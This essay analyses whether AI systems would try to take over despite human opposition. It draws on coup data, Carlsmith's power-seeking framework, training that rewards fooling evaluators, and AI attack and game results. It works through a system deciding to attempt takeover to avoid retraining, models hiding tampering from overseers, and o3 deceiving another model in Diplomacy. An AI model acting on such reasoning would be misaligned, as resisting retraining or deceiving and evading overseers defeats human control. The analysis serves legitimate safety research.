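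The results also depend on how many people are assumed to have known the secret. For the moon landing, Grimes counts all 411,000 people NASA employed at its peak, while Hagen thinks a few hundred might have been enough. With Grimes's value of $p$, 300 people would have a 94% chance of keeping a secret for 50 years. But if counting the whole staff is wrong for NASA, it is presumably also wrong for the National Security Agency. If only 300 people there knew about the surveillance, each was a hundred times more likely to leak than Grimes estimated, and a group of 300 would have an even chance of exposure within six years. The estimates are too uncertain to show which result is closer to the truth.

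A conspiracy can also succeed despite being exposed. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need only temporary and imperfect secrecy, and adds that leaks and confessions often fail to convince anyone. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, notes that arguments about leaks can't rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. An AI system might need few or no human helpers, in which case human leaks would pose little danger to it.

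Such a system would also risk investigation by outsiders, which Grimes leaves out. The company that built an AI system can search its records and examine its internal workings, which no detective can do to a human plotter. If the system runs as many copies, they may also tend to behave alike, so a thousand of them might all keep a secret or all give it away, whereas the same number of people would probably include a few with a guilty conscience.

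### What a failed attempt costs

Retaliation can affect a plan before it begins, because an agent that expects it may decide not to try. Suppose an agent values winning at $W$, losing at $L$ and not trying at $C$, and would win with probability $p$. On average, an attempt is worth $pW+(1-p)L$ to it, so it should try if

$$pW+(1-p)L>C.$$

Subtracting $L$ from both sides and dividing by $W-L$, which is positive because the agent would rather win than lose, gives the threshold

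$$p>p^{*}=\frac{C-L}{W-L}.$$

Suppose a system's developers are about to retrain it and replace its goals. The system values winning at 100 and losing at 0. Not trying is worth 5, because there is a small chance that the retraining won't work, so its threshold for trying is a 5% chance of success. If exposure is the only thing that could stop the 100-step plan, the plan succeeds 37% of the time and is well worth trying.

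A system that gets most of what it wants from the work people give it might value not trying at 90. Its threshold would then be 90%, making the same plan a terrible gamble. Harsher retaliation that lowers the value of losing to −100 would raise the threshold a lot for the system facing retraining but only slightly for this one.

| System | Winning | Losing | Not trying | Threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
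| Facing retraining | 100 | 0 | 5 | 5% |
| Facing retraining, harsher retaliation | 100 | −100 | 5 | 52.5% |
| Content with its work | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90% |
| Content with its work, harsher retaliation | 100 | −100 | 90 | 95% |

However, it is hard to see what the harsher retaliation would be. The obvious response to a failed attempt is to retrain the system or shut it down, and its developers were going to retrain it anyway. If losing is no worse than not trying, the threshold is zero and any chance of winning is worth taking. A threat deters a system only if it has something to lose, so improving what it gets if it behaves may work better than making the punishment worse.

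The value of not trying includes the chance to try later. Suppose a system would succeed with 30% probability today and 80% next year, with winning worth 100 and everything else worth nothing. Trying now is worth 30. If the system is sure to be running next year, waiting is worth 80, so it waits. If there is a 75% chance that its developers will replace it first, waiting is worth only 20, and it should try now. Good behaviour may therefore mean either that a system is content or that it expects better odds later.

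All this depends on the system's own estimate of its chances, which may be wrong. KataGo often rated its position as nearly won just before it lost. A system that overrated its chances in the same way might attack far too early. A failed attempt would warn people, though it could still do a lot of damage.

### How easy the classic argument needs takeover to be

Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, lists what must be true for an AI system to rationally attempt a takeover. The system must be able to plan, must act on its plans and stick to them, and must consider takeover among its options. It must also care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough for a takeover to be useful. For example, control gained next year would not help a system that has to fetch a coffee within five minutes. Finally, its incentives must favour its best plan for takeover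 over its best plan that doesn't involve takeover.

Carlsmith divides these incentives into five factors, most of which correspond to a term in the threshold. Non-takeover satisfaction is the value of not trying, ambition is the value of having taken over, and failed-takeover aversion is how bad it would be to lose. The probability of success is the $p$ that the threshold applies to. Inhibition is how much the system dislikes what it would have to do to take over, such as lying or killing, and it lowers the value of winning.

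He then restates the classic argument for catastrophe, which he finds in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and in the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. On this argument, people will build systems that can plan and that care about outcomes. Some of these systems will be able to take over very easily, in many different ways, and most of those will see at least some benefit in having taken over. With so many routes available, any rule against lying or killing will leave some route open, so these systems will take over.

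The argument that a system would try to take over depends heavily on the assumption that takeover is very easy. If success is nearly certain, the value of losing hardly matters, and a system should try whenever winning is even slightly better than not trying. Carlsmith recalls Bostrom's example of a system that wants at least one paperclip and takes over the world to make sure it has one. Suppose this system values winning at 100, losing at 0, and not trying at 99.99, because it is almost certain it already has a paperclip. It should then try only if its chance of success is above 99.99%. If opponents had even a 1% chance of stopping it, it would do better not to try. Carlsmith thinks the silliness of the example shows how little effort and risk Bostrom imagines takeover would involve.

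Even an easy takeover may not be attractive. Carlsmith suggests that someone might like to be handed a flourishing kingdom but not want it if they could get it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. Someone who wants both a paperclip and a week with their family might rather stay at home than spend a month conquering the world to check on the paperclip. One can assume that the system is powerful enough to take the kingdom undamaged, or to conquer the world without leaving home, but each such assumption requires a more extreme level of ability.

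Rules also become more useful if only a few routes to takeover exist. A system that could succeed only by hacking data centres or lying to people might not try if training, even fairly crude training, had made it averse to those things.

Opposition therefore affects whether a system has reason to attempt takeover, as well as whether it could succeed. If opponents make takeover hard, a system can find power useful, be able to get some, and still have no good reason to try for all of it. Carlsmith still finds the situation "extremely scary" if takeover becomes easy, and he is less hopeful about preventing a joint takeover by AI systems with different values than a takeover by a single system. But he thinks the incentives of weaker systems deserve much more attention, partly because those systems could help people prepare for stronger ones.

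### Compromise or takeover

The day after Carlsmith's post appeared, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued in a comment that seizing the world by force has downsides, and that an agent without overwhelming power will usually do better by working, trading and obeying the law. An AI system could grow very rich that way. The more a system can gain lawfully, the higher its threshold for trying to take over. If trade would bring it 60% of what it could get by taking over, and losing is worth nothing, its threshold is 60%. If the fighting would also destroy 30% of what there is to win, the threshold rises to about 86%.

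Barnett also thinks the usual argument for takeover proves too much, since most people don't share each other's values but seldom try to conquer each other. He argues that laws protect the strong as well as the weak, and that an AI system that helped to rob humans might later face the same treatment from newer systems. Similarly, he says, societies don't confiscate the wealth of everyone over 80, though the old could hardly prevent it, partly because younger people expect to be old themselves.

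This seems right for systems roughly as powerful as everyone else, but it is less convincing once they are much stronger. As the chance of success approaches certainty, the threshold stops protecting anyone, and a system will take over if it gains anything by it. Barnett answers that even a small loss from taking over may exceed the gain, since by then humans would own little worth taking. That could be true of a system with modest wants, but one that always wanted more resources would still want the remaining human share.

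Strong systems might also respect each other's property but not ours. European settlers had courts and property law but often broke their treaties with the people whose land they wanted. The 80-year-olds are safer partly because they can vote and because they have children who care about them.

A bargain also has to last. People would have to honor it even though the system can't sue them, and the system would have to honor it even after becoming strong enough to break it. A system that planned to take over in ten years might trade honestly for the first nine. Systems that kept growing richer by lawful means could also end up in control without attacking anyone. Barnett regards that outcome as much better than a violent takeover, but it would still leave people dependent on systems they could no longer overrule.

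### What coups show

Most people have no chance of conquering others, which weakens Barnett's observation that people rarely try. Army officers sometimes have a chance, and they try fairly often. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They compared 14 earlier datasets, checked the disputed cases against news reports, and found 457 attempts in 94 states, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

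The rate has stayed near that level. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* counts 491 coups since 1950, about half of them successful, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival* counts 245 leaders removed between 1950 and 2024, using later versions of the same data. Powell and Thyne still update their list and added an attempt in Niger in August 2026.

Half of coup attempts succeed, even though presidents have every reason to resist and usually have armed guards. This is limited evidence against the view that opposition makes power very hard to acquire, because a coup counts as a success if the plotters hold power for seven days, which is far less than lasting control of one country, let alone of humanity. The plotters are also insiders by definition, so they begin with rank, weapons and colleagues who are used to obeying them. An AI system would have similar advantages only if people had given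 them to it.

Coups also show that opponents don't always resist. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh drew on interviews with participants in Ghanaian coups and on data from around the world. He argued that a coup resembles a coordination game more than a battle or an election, because each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. Most officers want above all to avoid fighting their own side and to end up with the winners, so their expectations about who will win decide the outcome.

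Suppose an officer gains 10 by being on the winning side and loses 10 by being on the losing side. He should join the plotters if he thinks they have more than an even chance of winning. If every officer thinks so, they all join and the coup succeeds, but if none does, it collapses. The officers, their weapons and their opinion of the president are the same in both cases, and only their expectations differ. This is why plotters have so often headed for the radio station, and why one broadcast can also defeat them. In Spain in 1981, rebels were holding the parliament at gunpoint when King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and said that the Crown would not tolerate the attempt, and the coup was over within hours.

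The five states facing a conqueror all wanted to stop it, but each preferred to let the others do the fighting. Singh's officers may join a side they dislike. In both cases, the number who object to a seizure of power is a poor estimate of how many will resist it. A system that convinced people it had already won might meet little resistance, even if most of them opposed it. A trusted government could rally them very quickly by announcing that the system had not won.

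The success rate is also misleading because people choose when to try. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* points out that nobody stages a coup without some assurance of success, since failed plotters risk prison, exile or death. The 491 attempts are spread over more than 12,000 country-years, or about one for every 25 country-years. Many other officers presumably considered a coup during that time and decided against it.

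Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments have reason to invent them as an excuse for repression. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, includes plots that came to light. It lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, made up of 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never reached an attempt. The success rate is 54% for attempts alone and 41% with conspiracies included. The center defines coups more broadly than Powell and Thyne and, according to its version history, took 66 events from those they had discarded, so the two datasets aren't strictly comparable. Some of the 281 plots may be invented, and plots that nobody discovered are missing.

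The effect of these missing cases could be large. Of 100 groups of officers who would like to seize power, 90 might have a 5% chance of success and 10 a 50% chance. If only those 10 try, historians will record a success rate of about 50%, although the average chance across all 100 groups was 9.5%. Opposition stopped the other 90 without a fight, so they will not appear in a list of attempts.

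## Useful work that already has opponents

Officers planning a coup expect people to try to stop them, but so do trial lawyers, bond traders and bank fraud investigators in their everyday work. If much useful work already requires beating opponents, an AI system that learns to do useful work may also learn to beat opponents. Opposition would then distinguish power less sharply from other valuable things that are hard to get.

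### How much work has opponents

A mathematician's rivals may hope to publish first, but they can't make a correct proof wrong. Nobody is trying to make a new bridge fall, and engineers can test the design before construction. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman use bridges and software as examples of work that people can judge on its own merits. They contrast this with leading a company or a country, where nobody can be confident in a strategy before trying it.

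Their distinction is based on time and complexity, not opposition. They count winning a chess game as a short-term goal, even though it involves an opponent. Proving the Poincaré conjecture involved no opponent, but it took about twenty years from Richard Hamilton's first paper on the method to Grigori Perelman's solution.

Many people work against rivals who have to follow rules. Builders bid for the same contract, lawyers argue opposite sides of a case, and traders each try to get the better price. A smaller group faces opponents who break the rules, such as fraudsters, intruders in computer networks and, in war, enemy soldiers.

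GDPval, a collection of 1,320 work tasks that OpenAI published in 2025, gives a rough idea of what share of useful work has opponents. The tasks come from 44 occupations that people do mostly at a computer and that account for a large share of wages in the biggest sectors of the American economy. The table uses job titles to sort these occupations by whether they have opponents. An occupation counts as having opponents if doing it well regularly means getting the better of someone who is trying to prevent it. Competition between employers doesn't count, because nearly every job in a private company would then qualify.

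| Main opposition | Occupations | Number | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| People who break or evade rules | Compliance officers, police supervisors, private detectives, accountants and auditors, computer systems managers | 5 | 11% |
| Rivals who follow rules | Lawyers, estate agents, property brokers, purchasing agents, investment analysts, securities sales agents, sales managers, supervisors of non-retail sales staff, two kinds of wholesale sales representative | 10 | 23% |
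| Little or none | Nurses, engineers, software developers, pharmacists, editors and others | 29 | 66% |

Some of these placements are debatable. Most accountants deal with honest clients, and moving accountants and systems managers to the last row would raise that row's share to 70%. Counting journalists, film producers, financial managers and general managers as having rivals would lower the share to 57%. The list also leaves out politicians and soldiers, though soldiers make up only about 1% of the world's workers.

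So most valuable work probably has no opponents, but a third of these occupations do have them. The share of individual tasks with opponents is likely to be smaller, because even a trial lawyer spends many hours on research and paperwork that nobody is trying to spoil.

GDPval measures almost none of this opposition. A system receives a request and some files and returns a finished piece of work, which experts compare with a professional's. It could do well on every legal task without facing an opposing lawyer. The Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design, has the same limitation. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence of skill against opponents, even in occupations that require that skill.

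### Rivals who follow rules

A building firm that wins 30% of the contracts it bids for can do well. If it bids 20 times a year, it wins six contracts on average, and each failed bid wastes only the work of preparing it. If its first failure put it out of business, it would win an average of 0.43 contracts before closing. The losing bidders may complain, but they don't usually try to have the winner shut down, and they will probably bid against it again.

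Courts restrict both sides even more. In many countries, each side must show the other its relevant documents before a trial. Neither may bribe the judge or threaten a witness, and the loser can often appeal. A litigant therefore faces an opponent who investigates and adapts, but the litigant knows roughly what that opponent can do and how much there is to lose.

Competition under rules can still ruin the loser. A court may order a company to stop selling its main product, and a bankrupt trader can't win the money back. Some of these contests are also about power. In the earlier example, investors pay lawyers and bankers to help them take control of a company against its board's wishes, so the useful work in that case is acquiring power.

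An AI system attempting a takeover would have no such rules to protect it. Its opponents could cut off its electricity, seize its hardware or pass a law against it. The system would also have more options than a bidder, including lying, theft and blackmail, but it would need to prepare for many more countermoves.

Fraud investigators and network defenders are used to opponents who ignore rules, but they usually work from a safer position than a system acting against humanity would. They have the law and the police on their side, and missing one fraudster seldom puts the bank out of business. Military work is the closest match among paid occupations, because the enemy spies, adapts and tries to destroy the other side. But an army normally has the support of a government and a population, which such a system would lack.

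### Skills that carry over

An estate agent who wants to know the lowest price a seller will accept has to work out what the seller wants, knows and believes. A plotter has to do the same to guess whether a general will join a coup. A barrister preparing to question a witness thinks through the possible answers and what to ask after each, and a plotter can use the same kind of planning.

Bluffing is similar in both settings, up to a point. Suppose a poker player bets 100 chips into a pot of 100. The opponent must pay 100 for a chance to win 200. If more than a third of such bets are bluffs, the opponent gains by always paying, and if fewer than a third are, the opponent gains by always folding. A player who bluffs exactly a third of the time gives the opponent nothing to exploit. A lawyer who threatens to take weak cases to trial has much the same problem, as does a plotter who announces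 that the army has joined him. But the plotter may get only one chance to bluff, whereas the poker player and the lawyer can carry on after some of their bluffs fail.

A commenter on *The bullseye framework: my case against AI doom* argues that taking control of humanity has a lot in common with running a multinational corporation, since both involve engineering, research, managing large organisations and communicating with people and other AI systems. Someone objected in reply that an agent would have to be close to the best in all these areas to conquer the world, which is extremely unlikely for any human. The comparison with a single human isn't decisive, because corporations employ specialists instead of relying on one person who is good at everything, and a group of AI systems could divide the work in the same way.

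### Learning by playing against oneself

Developers could train a system in any skill it doesn't pick up from ordinary work. The best-known method is self-play, which is how KataGo learned Go. A program starts by playing almost random moves against itself. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero searched through possible continuations before each move. Training then adjusted its network to prefer the moves that the search had favoured and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network produced better games for the next round of training.

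In self-play, a program plays a copy of itself, so its opponent is always about as good as it is and it wins about half its games. A beginner who played only champions might win one game in 10,000 and learn very little about which moves had helped. AlphaGo Zero, which learned through self-play, won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol (Mind Matters, 2021). In the same article, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calls games "a very, very unusual thing".

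Barak and Edelman give two reasons why this success may not extend to the real world. A board game allows few legal moves, and a program can go back to an earlier position to see how a different move would have turned out. A learner that can't go back, and gets a reward only at the end, may rarely get that far. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, the learner will finish a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts.

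This is a problem for any long task, with or without an opponent. Practising in a simulation would avoid it, but opponents are hard to simulate. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that battles and elections are probably too complex for anyone, however clever, to understand perfectly. If so, they are also too complex to simulate perfectly, and a system that practised on a simulation might learn tricks that work only in the simulation.

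A rough simulation can still teach something. In 2017 researchers at Facebook trained programs to negotiate over how to divide a few books, hats and balls, each worth a different amount to each side. Without being told to bluff, the programs learned to feign interest in an item they didn't value so they could later give it up as a concession. But when both sides kept learning, their messages drifted from normal English, so the researchers held one side fixed.

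### When training rewards results

Training for cooperative work might also teach a system to beat opponents, because somebody has to check the work. Developers can supervise the process, by judging the steps a system takes, or the outcome, which *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* describes as improving the system according to how well it does in practice. *Mechanism 1*, a comment on Barak and Edelman's essay, argues that supervising outcomes sets an AI system and its overseers against each other even on short tasks.

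In the comment's example, a company wants an AI system to write good code. Its staff could judge the code by reading it and asking for an explanation, or they could run it, measure the computing resources it uses and see what users report in the first hour. Running it is usually the better test, so companies have a strong reason to reward outcomes. But code can get good results in that hour either by working well or by hiding errors, altering logs and deleting complaints, and training based only on those results will reward both.

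The researcher Scott Emmons explains his formal account of the problem in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. He measures how much a human evaluator overestimates what a system has achieved. One condition for what he calls deceptive inflation is that this overestimate is larger than it would be for the system that best served the evaluator's real preferences. For example, an honest program might be worth 6 points and score 6, while a worse one is worth 4 but scores 9 because it hides its error messages. The overestimate rises from 0 to 5, and training for the highest score favours the worse program.

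A system can learn to fool its evaluators without any intent to deceive. In an experiment that OpenAI described in 2017, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. They did this by choosing between video clips of its attempts. The hand learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping. The program had no notion of an audience, so it wasn't an opponent in the usual sense. But the training process can still act like an adaptive opponent. If the researchers had moved the camera and trained the program again, it might well have found another trick.

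According to *Mechanism 1*, the greater danger is how companies respond. If they discover tampering weeks later and train against it, the system may learn either not to tamper or to tamper only in ways that nobody will discover. In the comment's example, 95% of systems have short-term goals and tamper whenever they can, while 5% have long-term goals and avoid getting caught. If each round of correction removed half of the first group and none of the second, systems with long-term goals would make up 63% of those left after five rounds. The commenter's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if training methods stayed roughly as they were.

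Edelman replied that hiding tampering almost perfectly would be very hard, even for a superhuman system. Some of the damage would show, and much of the harm would fall on the company, as it would if it hired a dishonest employee. Another commenter doubted that this would be enough, because companies could train away the failures they saw and leave the cause in place. The disagreement depends largely on how quickly the damage appears. A company has good reason to find the cause if it loses customers within a week, but it may settle for removing the symptoms if the losses would take five years to arrive.

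Barak proposed dividing the work among separate AI systems, which would propose a new feature, write the code, test it and evaluate the result. Each would have its own simple measure of success, such as whether a web page loads faster. He and Edelman also argue in their essay that a system rewarded for each task separately has no reason to accept a low reward now for a higher one later. It wouldn't, for example, write a faulty test so that its future code could pass.

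This is a reasonable defence against long schemes but not against cheating within a single task. David Lindner, discussing a related training method on AXRP (2025), says an agent can still have an incentive to win approval by bad means within one step. Barak's plan also creates new opponents, since he suggests rewarding the tester for finding bugs and the programmer for avoiding them. The commenter pointed out that a tester rewarded this way might lie about how serious a bug was. Barak later said he wouldn't simply put the two in a zero-sum game.

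### Attacks are easy to check

A commenter named Vanessa argued that people who wanted help from short-term AI systems in a cyberwar would have to tell them what counts as hacking, or as preventing it, and that this could be hard to define. Barak answered that hacking is "a fairly well-specified endeavor", since experts catalogue and score vulnerabilities and anyone can check whether exploit code works. Vanessa objected that a proof of security holds only if its assumptions are true. If a proof assumes perfect hardware, an attacker might exploit a hardware fault, and it is even less clear how anyone would verify defences against biological attacks.

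Barak's answer works better for attack than for defence. A successful break-in proves that a system has a flaw, but defenders can't be sure they have fixed every flaw. Since developers can easily score break-ins, they can train an AI to attack software much as they train it to program. This is a problem for the strong claim, because at least one important skill for dealing with opponents can come from training on short tasks with clear results. Staying hidden in a network is harder to score, because the people who notice an intruder may not react until later.

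### What is left of the contrast

Useful work that involves opponents differs from the pursuit of power in what the opponents may do and what happens to the loser. Apart from war, few occupations combine unrestricted opponents with the risk that one failure will be final. Practice in bidding or litigation would help a system understand its opponents, but it could also teach habits that work only when the system can try again.

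Banks, law firms and armies will pay for systems that are good at beating opponents, so developers have a commercial reason to train such systems. Even developers who sell only cooperative systems might teach them to fool the people who check their work. This narrow skill would be little use against an army, but those people are also the ones most likely to notice the first steps of a takeover.

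## How AI systems perform with and without opponents

Tests can show how well current AI systems cope with opponents. The most useful evidence would compare the same system's scores on tasks of the same length with and without opponents. Researchers have plenty of scores on tasks without opponents, far fewer on tasks with them, and hardly any that allow this comparison.

### Tasks measured in human time

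METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task an AI system can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as recognising a type of program from its file name, took a person a few seconds. One of the harder tasks, making a program for testing trading strategies run much faster, took eight hours. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts. AI agents then tried the same tasks, and the researchers fitted a curve for each agent relating its success rate to the time people took.

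An agent's 50% horizon, $h$, is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%. A second number, $\beta$, describes how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The formula in a note by METR (2026) then gives the length of task that the agent completes with any probability $p$:

$$t_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which makes $\beta$ about 0.86. With that value, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 8 hours and a 99% horizon of only about 12 minutes. The 99% figure extrapolates the curve too far to be reliable, but it shows how much the horizon depends on the required success rate. An agent that can try again after failing may be able to take on tasks as long as its 50% horizon, but one whose opponents will shut it down after a single failure has to keep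 to tasks much closer to its 99% horizon.

In early 2025 the best systems had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR published its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year.

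The speed of this growth is better established than the horizons themselves. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that every variation of the method changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But if the errors in the human times were as large as the differences between people, the horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short.

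The same proportional increase in human time can also mean different increases in difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If human time is an uneven measure of difficulty even among software tasks, it is unlikely to be precise for comparing software tasks with a boardroom fight.

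### Mistakes that nobody exploits

Few of METR's original tasks involved an opponent. Five required code that would withstand an adversary, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes on their tasks seldom have the consequences they would have against competing agents. An agent that breaks its own program can usually read the error message and fix it, with no opponent exploiting the mistake in the meantime.

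To see how much such differences matter, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, features common in real work but rare in tests. The factors include whether resources are limited, whether the situation is new, whether the environment changes by itself and whether a mistake can be irreversible. Another is whether suboptimal behaviour gets exploited, as it would be by a competitor. They scored no task above 8 out of 16, but thought writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

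Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but over the years they improved about as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones, with no sign of levelling off. The middle claim predicts this pattern for opposition, which would lower success rates at a given length without making the task permanently impossible. The support is weak, though, because a task can get a high messiness score for being new and short of resources without involving an opponent. Opposition is only one of the sixteen factors in the score, and its effect could be much larger or smaller than the average.

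Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Reliability helps against any opponent, but a system can use its ability to recover from a mistake only if the opponent leaves time for it. This is a more specific reason to doubt that time horizons carry over to contests.

If an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong and repairs half of its mistakes, it has an even chance of completing 138 steps. If it learns to repair 99% of its mistakes, it has an even chance of completing about 6,900, fifty times as many. Against an opponent who turns every mistake into defeat, the agent would have an even chance of completing 69 steps, both before and after this improvement.

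A working week is about fifty times as long as 50 minutes. Better recovery can't explain that whole rise, because models also reason better and use tools better. But a horizon by itself doesn't show how much of it depends on second chances, so an agent's horizon against opponents may have grown more slowly.

METR's November results also include tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task involved an opponent, but both lack a quick way to check answers, which developers rely on when they train models to program.

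Planners often can't check their guesses about opponents without acting on them. Investors, for example, can't find out how a board will react to an offer without making it. If an AI system turns out to be poor at such guesses, the cause may be slow and ambiguous feedback, which also makes some cooperative work hard. That explanation would count against the strong claim.

### Networks that nobody was defending

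Some of the longest tests of AI systems in an adversarial field come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It has built simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges, in which an AI agent starts with a foothold and tries to gain complete control. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company's network. Gaining complete control of it takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

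Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system, though it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

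A month later the institute tested a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Six successes in ten attempts at The Last Ones are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%. But no model had completed Cooling Tower before, so the improvement is probably real.

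If success required completing 32 equally hard steps, 3 successes in 10 would mean a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and 6 in 10 would mean about 98.4%. These rates count a step as a success even if the model made mistakes and then corrected them, which it could do freely. The institute warned that its networks had no active defenders, meaning people or programs that detect and respond to an attack as it happens. The networks also lacked defensive software that real companies often have, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

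Even a small chance of detection at each step would greatly reduce the success rate. If each of the 32 steps carried a 2% risk that somebody would notice and stop the attack, a success rate of 60% would fall to 31%. With a 5% risk, it would fall to about 12%. Nobody knows the actual risk, and it could be high, since an agent that has never been penalized for setting off alerts has had no reason to learn to avoid them.

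The results are still worrying for anyone whose network resembles the simulated ones. Many small organisations have nobody watching for intruders at night, and some never do, so the success rates measured without defenders may be fairly accurate for them.

### Adding a defender

The Decoder reported that by May 2026 the institute was building harder tests with active defences. In June, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) published *Synthetic APTs*, a study that set AI attackers against AI defenders on each of two simulated networks, one for a business and one for a military organisation. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops AI for cybersecurity.

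The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five known hacking groups. The defender was either the same model or a smaller one developed by Alias Robotics. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare before the two sides competed for about five and a half hours. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the attacker gained control of the whole domain or spread to at least three machines.

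All ten attacks on the business network succeeded, while all ten on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. Neither the hacking group that the attacker imitated nor the choice of defender changed the result.

| Test in 2026 | Attacker | Active defender? | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| The Last Ones, first test | Mythos Preview | No | 3 of 10 | AISI |
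| The Last Ones, second test | Newer Mythos Preview | No | 6 of 10 | Shah |
| Cooling Tower, second test | Newer Mythos Preview | No | 3 of 10 | Shah |
| Business network | Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 10 of 10 | Balassone and colleagues |
| Military network | Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 0 of 10 | Balassone and colleagues |

Claude Opus 4.6 usually got about halfway through The Last Ones with nobody resisting, yet it won every time against a defender on the business network. The networks differ, and taking over three machines on the business network is much easier than completing the 32 steps of The Last Ones, so these results are not evidence that the defender helped. The layout of a network seems to matter so much that comparing success rates on different networks reveals very little about the effect of a defender.

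It isn't clear that the defenders saved the military network. Balassone and colleagues mention an earlier study by some of the same researchers, on what they call dynamic cyber ranges, in which an AI attacker without opposition needed about 48 hours in total to take over a military network of this kind and about 4 hours for a business network. If the two military networks were similar, an attacker with five and a half hours might have failed even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues reply that more time would not have helped, because the attackers had run out of ideas and were repeating themselves well before the end. That may be true, but only a run without a defender could show whether the defender was the reason they failed.

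In the earlier study, attackers succeeded 0 to 55% less often against AI defenders than in the same kind of attack without a defender. The defenders were language models, and an experienced human team might have done better, or might have been too slow.

### Games, bargaining and business

Language models also face opponents in strategic games, some of which allow a comparison with cooperation. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Elif Akata and colleagues had several models play simple two-player games repeatedly. In one, the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do badly if both betray. OpenAI's GPT-4 did well at this game, but it never cooperated again after the other player betrayed it once.

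GPT-4 did worse in a game where the main difficulty is coordination. Two friends want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. The sensible arrangement is to take turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite even when its partner was alternating, so they ended up in different places half the time. When the researchers asked it to predict its partner's choice before choosing, it began to take turns. The model could apparently anticipate the other player but didn't use this ability unless prompted.

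The model was better at protecting itself than at cooperating, which is the reverse of what the strong claim would suggest. However, the games are very small, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Neither game is purely adversarial either. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players can gain by cooperating.

The game Diplomacy is a richer test because its seven players, who represent European powers before the First World War, negotiate in private, move simultaneously and don't have to keep their promises. In June 2025 Alex Duffy, of the media company Every, described a series of games between language models. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, largely because it was good at deceiving the others. In one game it persuaded Claude Opus 4 to join a coalition by promising a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow, and then betrayed Opus.

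Claude Opus 4 was among the strongest programming models of the time, but a fairly simple lie still deceived it. The reason may have been its character more than its ability. Anthropic trains its models to be honest and cooperative, and a player who prefers not to deceive anyone has a disadvantage in Diplomacy. The distinction matters for judging the danger of a takeover, because a system that chose to deceive people would not have this disadvantage.

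Poker leaves less room for such preferences, since bluffing is part of the game. In October 2025, nine language models played several thousand hands of no-limit Texas hold'em in an online tournament, each starting with $100,000 in play money. The o3 model finished first with a profit of about $37,000, and Meta's Llama 4 lost everything. Poker involves so much luck that a few thousand hands can't reliably separate closely matched players. The models played only each other, so the results don't show how they would have done against a good human.

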